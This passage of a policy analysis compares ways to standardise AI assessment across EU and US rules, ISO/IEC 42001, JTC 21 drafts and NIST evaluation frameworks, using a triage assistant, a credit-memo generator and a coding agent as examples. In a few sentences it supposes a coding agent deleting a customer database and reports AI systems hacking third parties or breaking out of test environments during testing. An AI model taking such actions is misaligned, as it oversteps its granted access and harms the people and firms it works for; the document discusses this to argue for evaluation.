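Even a cost of €150,000 is a lot for a start-up with 20 employees. The interviews by Kilian and colleagues also support part of the industry's complaint. Experienced healthcare companies said they found it hard to align the AI Act with device law, particularly for products that combine image processing with a language model. But Kilian and colleagues also found that companies in regulated sectors such as healthcare seemed better placed to adapt, because they already knew how to document and defend a product. Companies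 in education, which lacked this experience, struggled more. To measure duplication properly, someone would have to follow the same product through both assessments and count the work that the second one repeated.

### What sector law leaves out

The testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab (2026) examined how far the sector laws contain AI-specific requirements. According to DIGITALEUROPE, it found none in 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A. DIGITALEUROPE replies that this describes the law before any move to Section B, which would bring in the missing requirements. That is a fair reply about the end state, but it weakens the claim that sector law is already sufficient. A general duty to manage risk can cover AI, but a law that never mentions training data leaves a lot to the individual assessor's judgement.

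BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026) gives the fullest list of gaps for medical devices. The European consumer organisation sent this letter to the Commission in July, with groups representing doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and others. The signatories say that removing devices from the Act would remove its safeguards on training data, bias, transparency and human oversight, including protection against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A nurse who sees the triage assistant mark a patient as non-urgent may stop looking for signs that it is wrong. The signatories add that device law has no basis for some of the Act's requirements, such as its duties for organisations that use an AI system, like the hospital in the triage example.

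The machinery deal gives some support to this worry. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect, including the technical requirements and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. It omits Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems and no longer applies directly to machinery. The claim that every obligation remains therefore seems wrong here, although a factory that uses an AI-controlled robot still has duties under workplace safety law. DIGITALEUROPE's summary of its critics includes the German trade union confederation, which warned in March that workers alongside such machines could lose protection.

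The other main worry is timing. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, predicted that moving all the Section A laws would leave a regulatory vacuum of 5 to 10 years. DIGITALEUROPE answers that delegated acts are much faster than new legislation, and that the certification industry has an interest in keeping mandatory third-party assessments. The second point is true, but manufacturers have an equally obvious interest in avoiding them. The Commission has about two years to write the replacement requirements for machinery, which will be a test of how long the process takes. If it misses the deadline, high-risk AI in machinery will have neither the AI Act's direct requirements nor their replacements.

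Stephen Gilbert, who studies medical device regulation, raises a similar concern in Medical Device Network. He says it is uncertain how, when or even whether all the AI Act's requirements would enter device law, and that important ones, such as human oversight, should not be left in "prolonged hiatus".

BEUC also argues that the EU had already dealt with most of the duplication. A device maker can keep one set of technical documents, combine its quality management systems, sign one declaration of conformity and report serious incidents through the existing device system. DIGITALEUROPE accepts that this reduces administrative steps, but says the substantive overlap remains because the assessor still has to apply both sets of requirements in full. That objection was a good one in April, but the equivalence rule now gives the Commission a way to remove the overlap without moving the whole sector,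 though it has yet to show that it will use the rule.

The separate revision of device law could still lead to the opposite result. MedTech Europe now calls that revision the critical vehicle for its campaign. According to BEUC, a draft opinion from Parliament's internal market committee rejects the proposal to move devices, although the full Parliament voted in March to move them along with everything else.

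### Systems that belong to no sector

The sector approach works best for products that already have a law, a regulator and experienced assessors, which the coding agent lacks. It is not a medical device, a machine or a toy, so no law in Annex I of the AI Act covers it. Annex III lists high-risk *uses* of AI instead of products, including emergency patient triage and the credit scoring of individuals, but not software development. It probably doesn't cover the memo generator either, since that system reads the accounts of companies, not individuals. Of the three systems, only the triage assistant clearly belongs to a sector that could take over its assessment under EU product law.

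A supporter of sector standards could fairly reply that product assessors will catch some of a coding agent's mistakes. If the agent writes faulty software for an insulin pump, the pump's assessor should find the fault. But the assessor checks the code, not the agent's conduct while writing it. If the agent deletes the software firm's customer database, it does serious damage that no product assessor would see.

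The general law doesn't fill this gap either, because its high-risk requirements cover only the products and uses on its lists. The Omnibus puts the EU's AI Office in charge of many systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which could include coding agents, but the Office can enforce only the obligations that apply to those systems. A general standard has the advantage that developers can use it without being legally required to. Kilian and colleagues expect companies outside the high-risk categories to follow the high-risk standards voluntarily, to reassure customers and limit their liability. A coding-agent developer could adopt a general robustness or oversight standard this way, but would get little use from one written for insulin pumps.

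The software industry could write its own standard for coding agents. But no regulator would require the standard, no notified bodies would check against it, and its main authors would probably be the companies that sell the agents. The hospital and the bank also use coding agents, so their regulators might write their own rules. The developer could then face three assessments of the same agent, the kind of duplication that device makers wanted to escape.

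## The case for one general standard with few sector additions

A general standard could replace the coding agent's three assessments with one, and it would cover the agent even if no sector took responsibility for it. Supporters would write nearly all the requirements once, for everyone, and let a sector add something only where its own law requires it.

Much of the appeal of a general standard is that it protects people equally across sectors. A biased model that rejects a job applicant wrongs her in much the same way as one that refuses her a loan, so it is hard to see why the bank should have to check for bias more carefully than the employer.

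A general standard would also make better use of assessors. Fewer than half of the EU's notified bodies for medical devices planned to work under the AI Act, and training separate AI assessors for medicine, finance, hiring and policing would stretch the supply further. Under one standard, an assessor trained to check a bias test could check it for both a hospital and a bank. Buyers would only have to learn what one certificate means.

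Finally, no sector could use its own profile to lower its requirements. That is a risk when the core is weak and organisations that will have to follow the profile help write it, as they do in finance.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known general standard is ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, published in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it, so a hospital, a bank and a software firm could all be certified to the same standard.

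The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. An organisation first identifies who has a stake in its AI and decides which activities its management system will cover (Clause 4). Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (Clause 5). It then assesses its risks, chooses controls and plans how to assess the effects of its AI on individuals and society (Clause 6). Clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents, and Clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. The organisation must then audit itself and review the results (Clause 9), and correct what went wrong (Clause 10).

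Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, which range from data quality to dealings with suppliers. The largest group, with nine controls, covers the life cycle of an AI system, including its design, testing and event logs. An organisation compares its own controls with these and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. The hospital, which bought its triage assistant, might exclude several development controls that the assistant's maker would need. The standard can therefore suit different users without a profile, but each organisation has to adapt it for itself.

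In ISO/IEC 42001, Annex B explains how to implement the controls, and Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk. Annex D, on use across sectors, is short. It gives health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy as examples, and suggests combining the standard with other management-system standards, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. It adds no requirements for any sector, and supporters of a general standard would want little sector material beyond this.

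The certificate gives little information about any particular system, because ISO's rules exclude performance levels from management-system standards. Organisations also choose the scope of their management systems, so a hospital's certificate might cover its appointment-booking chatbot but not its triage assistant.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not satisfy the AI Act. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it requested a separate standard. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains that a company already using ISO/IEC 42001 can map its existing work to the new standard, but the company still has to fill the gaps. One certificate that every buyer recognises is therefore some way off, even among general standards.

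### The general standards for the AI Act

The new standard comes from JTC 21, a joint committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. JTC 21 is covering them with general standards, most of which are still drafts (marked "prEN").

| Standard | What a provider has to do | AI Act article |
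|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Run procedures for design, testing, suppliers, changes, incidents and monitoring after sale | 17 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | 9 |
| prEN 18284, datasets | Manage data collection and preparation, and measure whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct | 10 |
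| prEN 18283, bias | Assess and treat unintended bias in data and models | Supports 10 |
| prEN 18229-1, trustworthiness | Keep logs, inform users and make human oversight possible | 12–14 |
| prEN 18229-2, trustworthiness | Meet requirements on accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Protect the system against attack | 15 |

By July 2026, JTC 21 had divided the first trustworthiness draft into separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

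Quality management coordinates the work done under the other standards. The triage assistant's developer would use the risk standard to identify missed heart attacks as a hazard, and the dataset standard to check that the training data included enough older patients. It would use the accuracy standard to measure how often the assistant missed heart attacks, and follow the oversight requirements so that a nurse could overrule the advice. Under the quality management standard, it would put someone in charge of each task and keep the evidence. A company that sells software for screening job applicants would go through the same steps with different hazards.

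Existing sector systems can fit into this arrangement. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the consultation draft of the quality standard, allows a device maker to build the new requirements into its ISO 13485 system instead of running a second system. JTC 21 is also working on supporting standards for evaluating language systems and computer vision, which divide AI by technology instead of by sector.

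The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) also lists a conformity assessment framework among the foundational standards. JTC 21 is preparing an overview of the whole set to help companies navigate it. The overview will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

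### The rush to finish

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025 and later moved the deadline to August 2026. It then became clear that JTC 21 would miss that date too, so at their meeting of 14–16 October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Under the changes described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. If the vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the usual second vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

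The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some experts in the working groups objected, and that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to address their concerns. The plan reduced most members' influence, since they would be commenting on a text that a few colleagues had written. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. Still, wide participation is particularly important for a general standard, because it will apply to hospitals even if nobody in the small group knows how a hospital works.

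A separate complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, about the transparency and inclusiveness of the whole process, had reached the European Ombudsman in July 2025, before the October decision. The Ombudsman's case file on the European Commission records the November 2026 outcome as no maladministration. But in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still asked for more openness.

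The technical boards had also decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone new JTC 21 projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, though they acknowledged that some of them met a market need. A sector that wanted its own addition from JTC 21 would probably have to wait until the general standards had got through their enquiries.

The quality management standard came out first. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025, but it failed the enquiry vote in January. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the population-weighted count, and drew 1,288 comments. It therefore could not take the shortcut open to drafts with a positive vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it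 in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

In early December, EN 18286 appeared to be the only standard in the table that had been published or cited. The German enquiry on the risk management draft had closed only on 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft had gone to enquiry in May (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*), as had the logging draft. A provider could therefore rely on a harmonised standard for its procedures, but not yet for the accuracy or robustness of its system. The Digital Omnibus has at least given providers more time.

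General standards have not stopped sectors from writing their own. According to ETUC's 2025 newsletter, the international AI committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 has "more and more vertical activities". It has joint groups for finance and health care, and the health group plans a framework for evaluating the safety and reliability of generative AI. People in these sectors evidently want more than a general standard gives them.

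### A sector layer that the EU dropped

Sustainability reporting offers a precedent for doing without sector standards. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 called for general standards for every company in scope and additional ones for particular sectors, such as oil and gas. The Commission adopted the twelve general standards in July 2023. It was supposed to adopt sector standards by June 2024, but Parliament and the Council postponed that deadline by two years.

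In February 2025, the Commission proposed abandoning the sector standards so that companies would not have to report more data. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025 that dropped the planned mandatory sector standards. Parliament approved the deal that month, and the Council approved it in February 2026.

The episode shows that lawmakers can drop a sector layer and keep the general one, but it is weak evidence about how much this saves. No company had ever reported under the sector standards, so dropping them only avoided a future cost. The same reform exempted most of the companies the directive would have covered. EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, also proposed cutting the mandatory data points in the general standards by about 60%. Most of the relief probably came from these two changes.

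Companies also still need to report what is particular to their sector. If an oil company has an important environmental impact that the general standards don't cover, it has to devise its own disclosure. A sector standard would have specified that disclosure, but without one, a rival may report the same impact differently. Such inconsistency may be tolerable in a report, which nobody passes or fails, but an assessment of the triage assistant has to end in a decision about whether the assistant is safe enough to use.

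### The missing pass mark

That decision is hard to make in a general standard because, as Bisconti and Galisai argue, no single pass mark suits every sector. Suppose the standard required every system to be right 95% of the time. A shop's chatbot that gets the returns policy wrong in one conversation out of 20 is a nuisance. A triage assistant that misses one emergency in 20 would miss 100 a year in a department that sees 2,000.

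Raising the mark to 99.9% would reduce the missed emergencies to two, but it would make testing far more expensive for the shop. To show with 95% confidence that a system is right at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent, representative cases without an error. For 99.9%, the tester needs about 3,000, and few shops would pay for that many to prevent wrong answers about returns.

Capping harm instead of errors would not solve this, because a cap ignores benefits. If a standard limited the chance of a death per use, the shop's chatbot would meet the limit easily and the triage assistant would not. But an assistant that misses 2% of emergencies may be well worth using if the nurses it helps would otherwise miss 5%. There is also no agreed way to weigh a death against an unfair refusal of credit or a deleted database.

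Supporters of a general standard have a better reply. The standard can require each provider to set and justify the number, so it doesn't need to contain one. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, takes this approach. Providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The triage assistant's developer would first adopt a policy for setting its criteria for acceptable risk. It would then decide how much risk of each kind could remain, and how much in total, given what the assistant is for and how people might misuse it. Next it would estimate the probability and severity of each harm, test the system, reduce the risks that were too high and check the remaining risks against its criteria. The 2025 draft of the quality standard also requires test plans to include numerical limits or other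 verifiable measures for accepting the results. If the shop chose to use the standard, it could follow the same procedure and set a much looser limit.

This is a good reply, and it has a precedent in medicine. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria without specifying what level of risk is acceptable. The approach is also stricter than the financial framework's monitoring objectives, because a provider has to defend its limit as well as keep to it. The draft risk standard requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a developer that tolerates 10% missed emergencies when its competitors miss 2% would struggle to justify its limit.

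But accepting this reply means giving up part of the original case. Like the two banks with their memo generators, two developers could both conform to the same standard even if one accepts 5% missed emergencies and the other accepts 8%. Patients would not get equal protection, and a hospital could not tell the products apart by their certificates. A general standard prevents a sector from weakening the requirements through a profile, but it still lets each provider choose its own limit. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, the AI Act also lets providers do their own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to approve the limit before the system goes on sale.

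If an independent assessor is involved, the limits developers set may converge. An assessor who has examined 30 triage assistants will know roughly what is achievable, and will probably question any developer that accepts more than, say, 3% missed emergencies. Medicine would then have a sector threshold in practice, but developers would learn of it only when an assessor objected to their own limit.

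## The case for a shared method without fixed tests

Assessors could settle on a limit for missed emergencies, such as 3%, only if developers counted them in roughly the same way. Supporters of a shared method don't think a standard should require this. The standard would explain how to design an evaluation and report the results, and evaluators would choose the tests.

Part of the argument is that tests serve different purposes. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a possible international standard, separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. Suppose the memo generator's specification says that every figure must match the borrower's accounts. The generator could meet that requirement and still be of little use to the loan committee if its memos never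 mentioned lawsuits against the borrower. To validate the generator, an evaluator has to know what this committee needs, and nobody could write that into a standard in advance.

The technology also makes a fixed list of tests hard to write. NIST points out that evaluators generally cannot formally verify a large model, that models may behave unpredictably inside a larger system, and that components and situations combine in far more ways than anyone can test. It concludes that the field is developing too quickly for a standard to prescribe technical methods yet.

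Published tests also become less useful over time. In its comments on the outline, Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, says this happens when test questions leak into the material that models learn from or can look up (contamination), or when the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them (saturation). It cites an analysis in which about 3% of benchmark questions were retrievable from public sources, and performance fell by 15% without the leak. The fall presumably applies only to the leaked questions, in which case the overall score would hardly have changed. Test designers can keep their questions secret. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST itself launched a common test programme in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data they have not seen. The programme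 starts with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Keeping the test questions secret solves only part of the problem, because developers can still tune a system to the kind of question they expect. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure. A developer that knows the triage test will consist of tidy, one-paragraph descriptions of symptoms has little reason to work on rambling ones.

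### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

The fullest version of the shared method is NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), released in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the AI Risk Management Framework calls for. The draft sets out four stages for an organisation to build its own assessment of an AI system, and is meant to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an agent.

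Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. In "articulate and organize", the organisation states what it wants to find out and plans the evaluation around that. In "define and construct", it decides what to measure and how. It then runs the evaluation ("apply and measure") and works out what the results mean for the decision it has to make ("synthesize and interrogate").

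The finished assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon, tests the system through Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the triage assistant, the hospital might first say that it wants nurses to see emergencies sooner without getting too many false alarms. One Block could then cover missed emergencies and another the nurses' workload. An Event might be a morning in which nurses use the assistant with actors playing patients, and a Tool might be software that compares the assistant's advice with that of a panel of doctors. The hospital might conclude that the assistant is good enough for adults but that there is too little evidence about children.

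The draft includes an example TEVV-Athlon to show how the parts fit together, and practical guidance on conducting one. According to Marks, it also warns about Goodhart's law and recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use. It has no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

NIST's consultation on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. By early December, NIST did not appear to have published the comments or a revised version, so most of the public criticism of this approach comes from consultations on two related documents, the 2025 outline and a guide to benchmarks.

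### What the related documents fix

The 2025 outline would standardise terms and reporting requirements. For example, it treats testing as only one way of evaluating a system. Interviews with users can be part of an evaluation, but they are not a test because they don't follow a strictly repeatable procedure. Evaluators would have to report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they generalise, and why they made the choices they did.

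The outline also shows how a badly chosen objective can spoil an evaluation. NIST says that if a firm wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model, the findings will leave out the surrounding infrastructure. The coding agent's model might refuse every malicious instruction while the agent's database password is stored in a file that anyone can read. An evaluator who follows the outline should notice this gap, though the outline doesn't specify which security tests to run.

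NIST plans to turn the outline into a "zero draft", a preliminary text it will give to the US committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work on AI. If the international committee accepts it, NIST will have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. In August 2026, NIST still listed only the outline for this draft. ANSI (2026) reports that the companion draft on documentation came out first.

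NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, is narrower and more practical. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a language model or agent a set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. The draft groups its practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Under the draft, evaluators should qualify their claims, but they choose the benchmark themselves. NIST presents it as voluntary and preliminary, and acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

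The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, built on that draft. Its best-practice document came out in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the network asks outside evaluators who use existing tests to keep full logs, record the exact model version and settings, report uncertainty, and check automated graders against human judgement on a sample.

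It even suggests how to split the test questions into three separate sets: 2 to 5 questions for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. Without the split, evaluators could tune the prompts to the questions that produce the reported score. A 200-case triage benchmark would have only 40 to 60 cases left for the final result. A claim of 95% accuracy requires 59 error-free cases, which even 60 barely covers, so the split would make a small benchmark hard to use for a safety claim. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set matters more.

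These more detailed rules apply to fewer systems and questions. The Network's document leaves out agent evaluations, so it gives the coding agent's evaluator only part of a method, although many of its practices also apply to agents. It also excludes studies of human uplift, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it, which is close to what the hospital wants to know about its nurses. NIST opened a separate draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in November. The Network's document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, including whether a score is good enough.

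### From six use cases to 107 scenarios

A general method would be more convincing if people could use it to produce detailed material for a sector. Choong, Greene and colleagues at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University tried this for finance in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026). They first wrote a worksheet for recording a use of AI, the sector, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the intended outcomes, the good and bad impacts, and the measures of success. They piloted it with experts in health care, content moderation and intelligence analysis before moving to finance.

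They then used the worksheet to interview 17 financial experts, in meetings of about an hour. The experts supplied six uses: cyber defence, software development, gathering evidence on financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, writing credit memos, and supporting call-centre staff. From these, the team generated 107 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, in three steps:

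1. The model wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario, based on the use case and the impacts that the experts had named. The researchers checked that each scenario was distinct and realistic.
2. The model added users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures of success, with NIST's Generative AI Profile as the guide to risks. The researchers checked these for accuracy and completeness.
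3. The model wrote a story about the system in use and an objective for red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers checked whether an evaluator could use the result.

Two researchers checked every scenario by hand, and the team reworded its prompts until the output was consistent. The team then sought more financial experts for a final review.

The credit-memo scenarios are specific. One covers loans to companies with many subsidiaries, another covers borrowers who break the conditions of a loan, and a third covers international lending, where the memo has to address exchange rates and political risk. These scenarios came from a general worksheet, and nobody had to write a financial standard first. Some of the material isn't specific to finance. The software scenarios include writing scripts to move a database, which is just as relevant to the software firm's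 coding agent, and Choong and colleagues note that such scenarios could serve several sectors.

The human checks were probably better at removing bad scenarios than at finding missing ones. A researcher can easily see that a proposed scenario is unrealistic, but may not know that the list omits something bankers worry about. The experts came largely from big institutions and described only internal uses, so covering a bank's public chatbot would need further work. The team had also not yet tested its scenario-scoring guide with experts.

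A scenario needs more detail before it can serve as a test. The international lending scenario describes what could go wrong, but an evaluator still needs sample accounts, a way to count errors and a limit on how many are acceptable. Choong and colleagues leave turning scenarios into working measures for later, and they do not report trying the scenarios on an AI system. They also say that nobody yet knows how similar two scenarios must be for a valid comparison.

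### Two faithful evaluations

Suppose two developers of triage assistants follow NIST's four stages carefully. Both want to know how often their assistant catches an emergency, and both run every test case five times because the answers vary. The first developer reports the average across all runs. The second developer wants to know whether nurses can depend on the answer, so they count an emergency as caught only if the assistant catches it in all five runs.

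If both assistants catch each emergency 95% of the time and their misses are random, the first developer will report 95% and the second about 77%. A third developer with an equally good assistant would report 99.9% if it took the majority answer from each set of five runs. The Network's document says that different ways of combining runs measure different things, and that evaluators should choose one that suits their purpose and record their choice. All three developers could follow that guidance and still report different figures.

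Now suppose each assistant always misses the same 5% of cases. All three methods would then give 95%. This difference matters because a developer can investigate a fixed group of failures, such as heart attacks in younger women, much more easily than random ones. It is one of the main points in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The Princeton researchers studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that models with similar accuracy could differ a lot in reliability. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models may have closed some of that gap, but an evaluator who runs each task once could not tell.

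The Princeton University researchers therefore want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They say the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want reports to show how much results vary between runs. If a report gave the result of every run, a reader could recalculate the second developer's 77% as an average and see that the two assistants performed equally well.

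Better reporting can't fix every difference, though. If one developer used neat case descriptions written by doctors and the other used misspelled messages from patients, no calculation could turn one score into the other. Somebody would have to test both assistants on the same cases. The margins of error may also differ, because they depend on the statistical method. NIST found that one method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do, using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

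### What the critics want to fix

Several organisations that support NIST's approach still asked it to standardise more. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised the outline for not mandating particular methods, but asked for a standard library of mathematically defined metrics so that results would be comparable "across different organizations and industries". Organisations would choose from the library according to their context and appetite for risk. A shared library would stop two developers from using the same name for different calculations, but it would not make them choose the same metric.

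TechNet also wanted a common severity scale for flaws, modelled on the one security specialists use for software vulnerabilities. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, made a similar request on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and asked for examples from individual sectors. A severity scale would help a software firm decide which of its coding agent's faults to fix first. But neither letter explains how a single scale could rank harms from different sectors.

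Hugging Face supported the framework but wanted NIST to provide accepted thresholds for the validity and reliability of *evaluations*. For example, a standard could require two doctors who label the test cases to agree at least 90% of the time on which ones are emergencies, but leave open how many emergencies an AI assistant may miss. This seems a good compromise, since it would rule out poor evaluations in every sector without setting one pass mark for all of them. The right level of agreement may still vary by sector, because doctors can probably agree on a heart attack more easily than bankers can on a risky loan.

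Hugging Face's other main objection was that TEVV is only one kind of AI evaluation. It cited *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a review that uses "TEVV" for work aimed at guarantees or bounds on performance. The review found few examples of such work at recent AI conferences and in journals, partly because the work requires a deep understanding of the system. NIST uses "evaluation" much more broadly, to include benchmarks and studies of users, so some of this disagreement is about words. But readers who take "TEVV" in the narrower sense might expect a guarantee that NIST's method doesn't offer.

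*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) goes further, arguing for consistent checks against public safety benchmarks, with standardised testing tools. Taylor, who established NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs Axiomatic AI, was responding to reports that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. Such incidents make a fairly strong case for some common tests. Every developer of a powerful agent could check whether it breaks out of a test environment, whatever the agent's sector, and a government would want to compare the results.

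Marks defends the flexible approach by arguing that a passing score can give managers false confidence. He thinks they should ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why those measurements were used, what limited the results and what was left untested. He would ask the same questions about a supplier's impressive benchmark results, which may have little bearing on how the buyer intends to use the system.

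This is a good answer for an organisation examining its own system. The hospital can decide whether to keep using its triage assistant without knowing how it compares with one in another country. But it does need a comparison to choose between two products, and the developers have a strong incentive to design evaluations that favour their own. Marks's four questions would help the hospital spot such an evaluation, but they wouldn't show which assistant misses fewer emergencies.

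An assessor who has to issue a certificate has a similar problem. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate could show that a developer followed the process, but not that the assistant is safe. Marks accepts this when he says organisations should not aim to show that a system has "passed TEVV".

Hospitals could get comparable results by working through the four stages together. They would agree on what they want from a triage assistant, choose one set of cases and one way to count misses, and ask every developer to use them. If they also agreed on a limit for misses, they would have written much of a sector profile. The shared method could therefore be a way to write profiles as well as an alternative to them, although hospitals would have to give up some freedom to design their own tests.

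## How much a medical, a financial and a coding assessment have in common

If hospitals did write a triage profile, tying it to a core would be worthwhile only if banks and software firms wanted many of the same things checked. US authorities ask similar questions about all three example systems, but the consequences for a developer that has no good answer vary much more.

### The triage assistant

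The triage assistant has the strictest regulator of the three, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA regulates software with a medical purpose as a device, and a developer would generally need FDA authorisation before selling an assistant like this one.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, from January 2025, is still a draft, and an FDA agenda puts it on the "B-list" of guidance to finalise. It includes advice on testing whether people can use a device properly and an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works.

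The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a developer describe planned changes in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains, though some other changes still need one. The triage assistant's plan might cover retraining on recent patient messages, but probably not letting the assistant order an ambulance.

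For generative AI, the most detailed document is a discussion paper from August 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page on the paper, states explicitly that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society for regulatory professionals. Developers don't have to follow the paper yet, but it gives a good idea of what a medical profile might contain.

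The FDA's discussion paper rates each function of a device on two scales, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The scales are how independently the function acts, from giving general information to acting with no supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain rates high, even though it is only information, while advice on treating a poison ivy rash rates low. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating.

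The developer would then test the device on up to ten elements, depending on its use and risk. These include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking the right follow-up questions, getting doses right, and performing consistently across repeated runs and different groups of patients. Errors in both directions would count, so an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would do badly. Under the paper's proposal, the developer would also test the finished product instead of the language model alone, and set the criteria for passing beforehand. The judge of the answers, whether a person or another language model, should be independent of the developers of both the device and its language model.

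Good results on these tests might not be enough. Innolitics lists five ways to confirm them in more realistic conditions. The developer could test the assistant on past patient records, or in a shadow deployment, where it runs in the hospital but the nurses don't see its advice. The developer could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA would not necessarily require one for every device.

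Voluntary schemes address many of the same topics. BS 30440, a 2023 British standard for validating health-care AI, sets auditable criteria that cover a product from conception to monitoring in use. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems and technology companies, has published a model card template and has worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, on guidance for using AI responsibly. A hospital could ask its supplier to meet the British standard or complete the model card, but only a regulator such as the FDA can keep the assistant off the market.

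### The memo generator

From 2011, the main US guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 describes a sensible way for a bank to assess a model. The bank states what the model is for, tests it, and validates it by examining its design, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. People with enough expertise, independence and influence should be able to challenge the model and get it changed. The more the model matters to the bank's decisions, the more thorough the assessment should be.

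None of the guidance formally applies to the memo generator, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The memo generator might not count as a model anyway, since the guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a memo is mostly text. The guidance therefore covers the bank's old statistical credit score but not the system that may invent a borrower's debt. In April the OCC said the three regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

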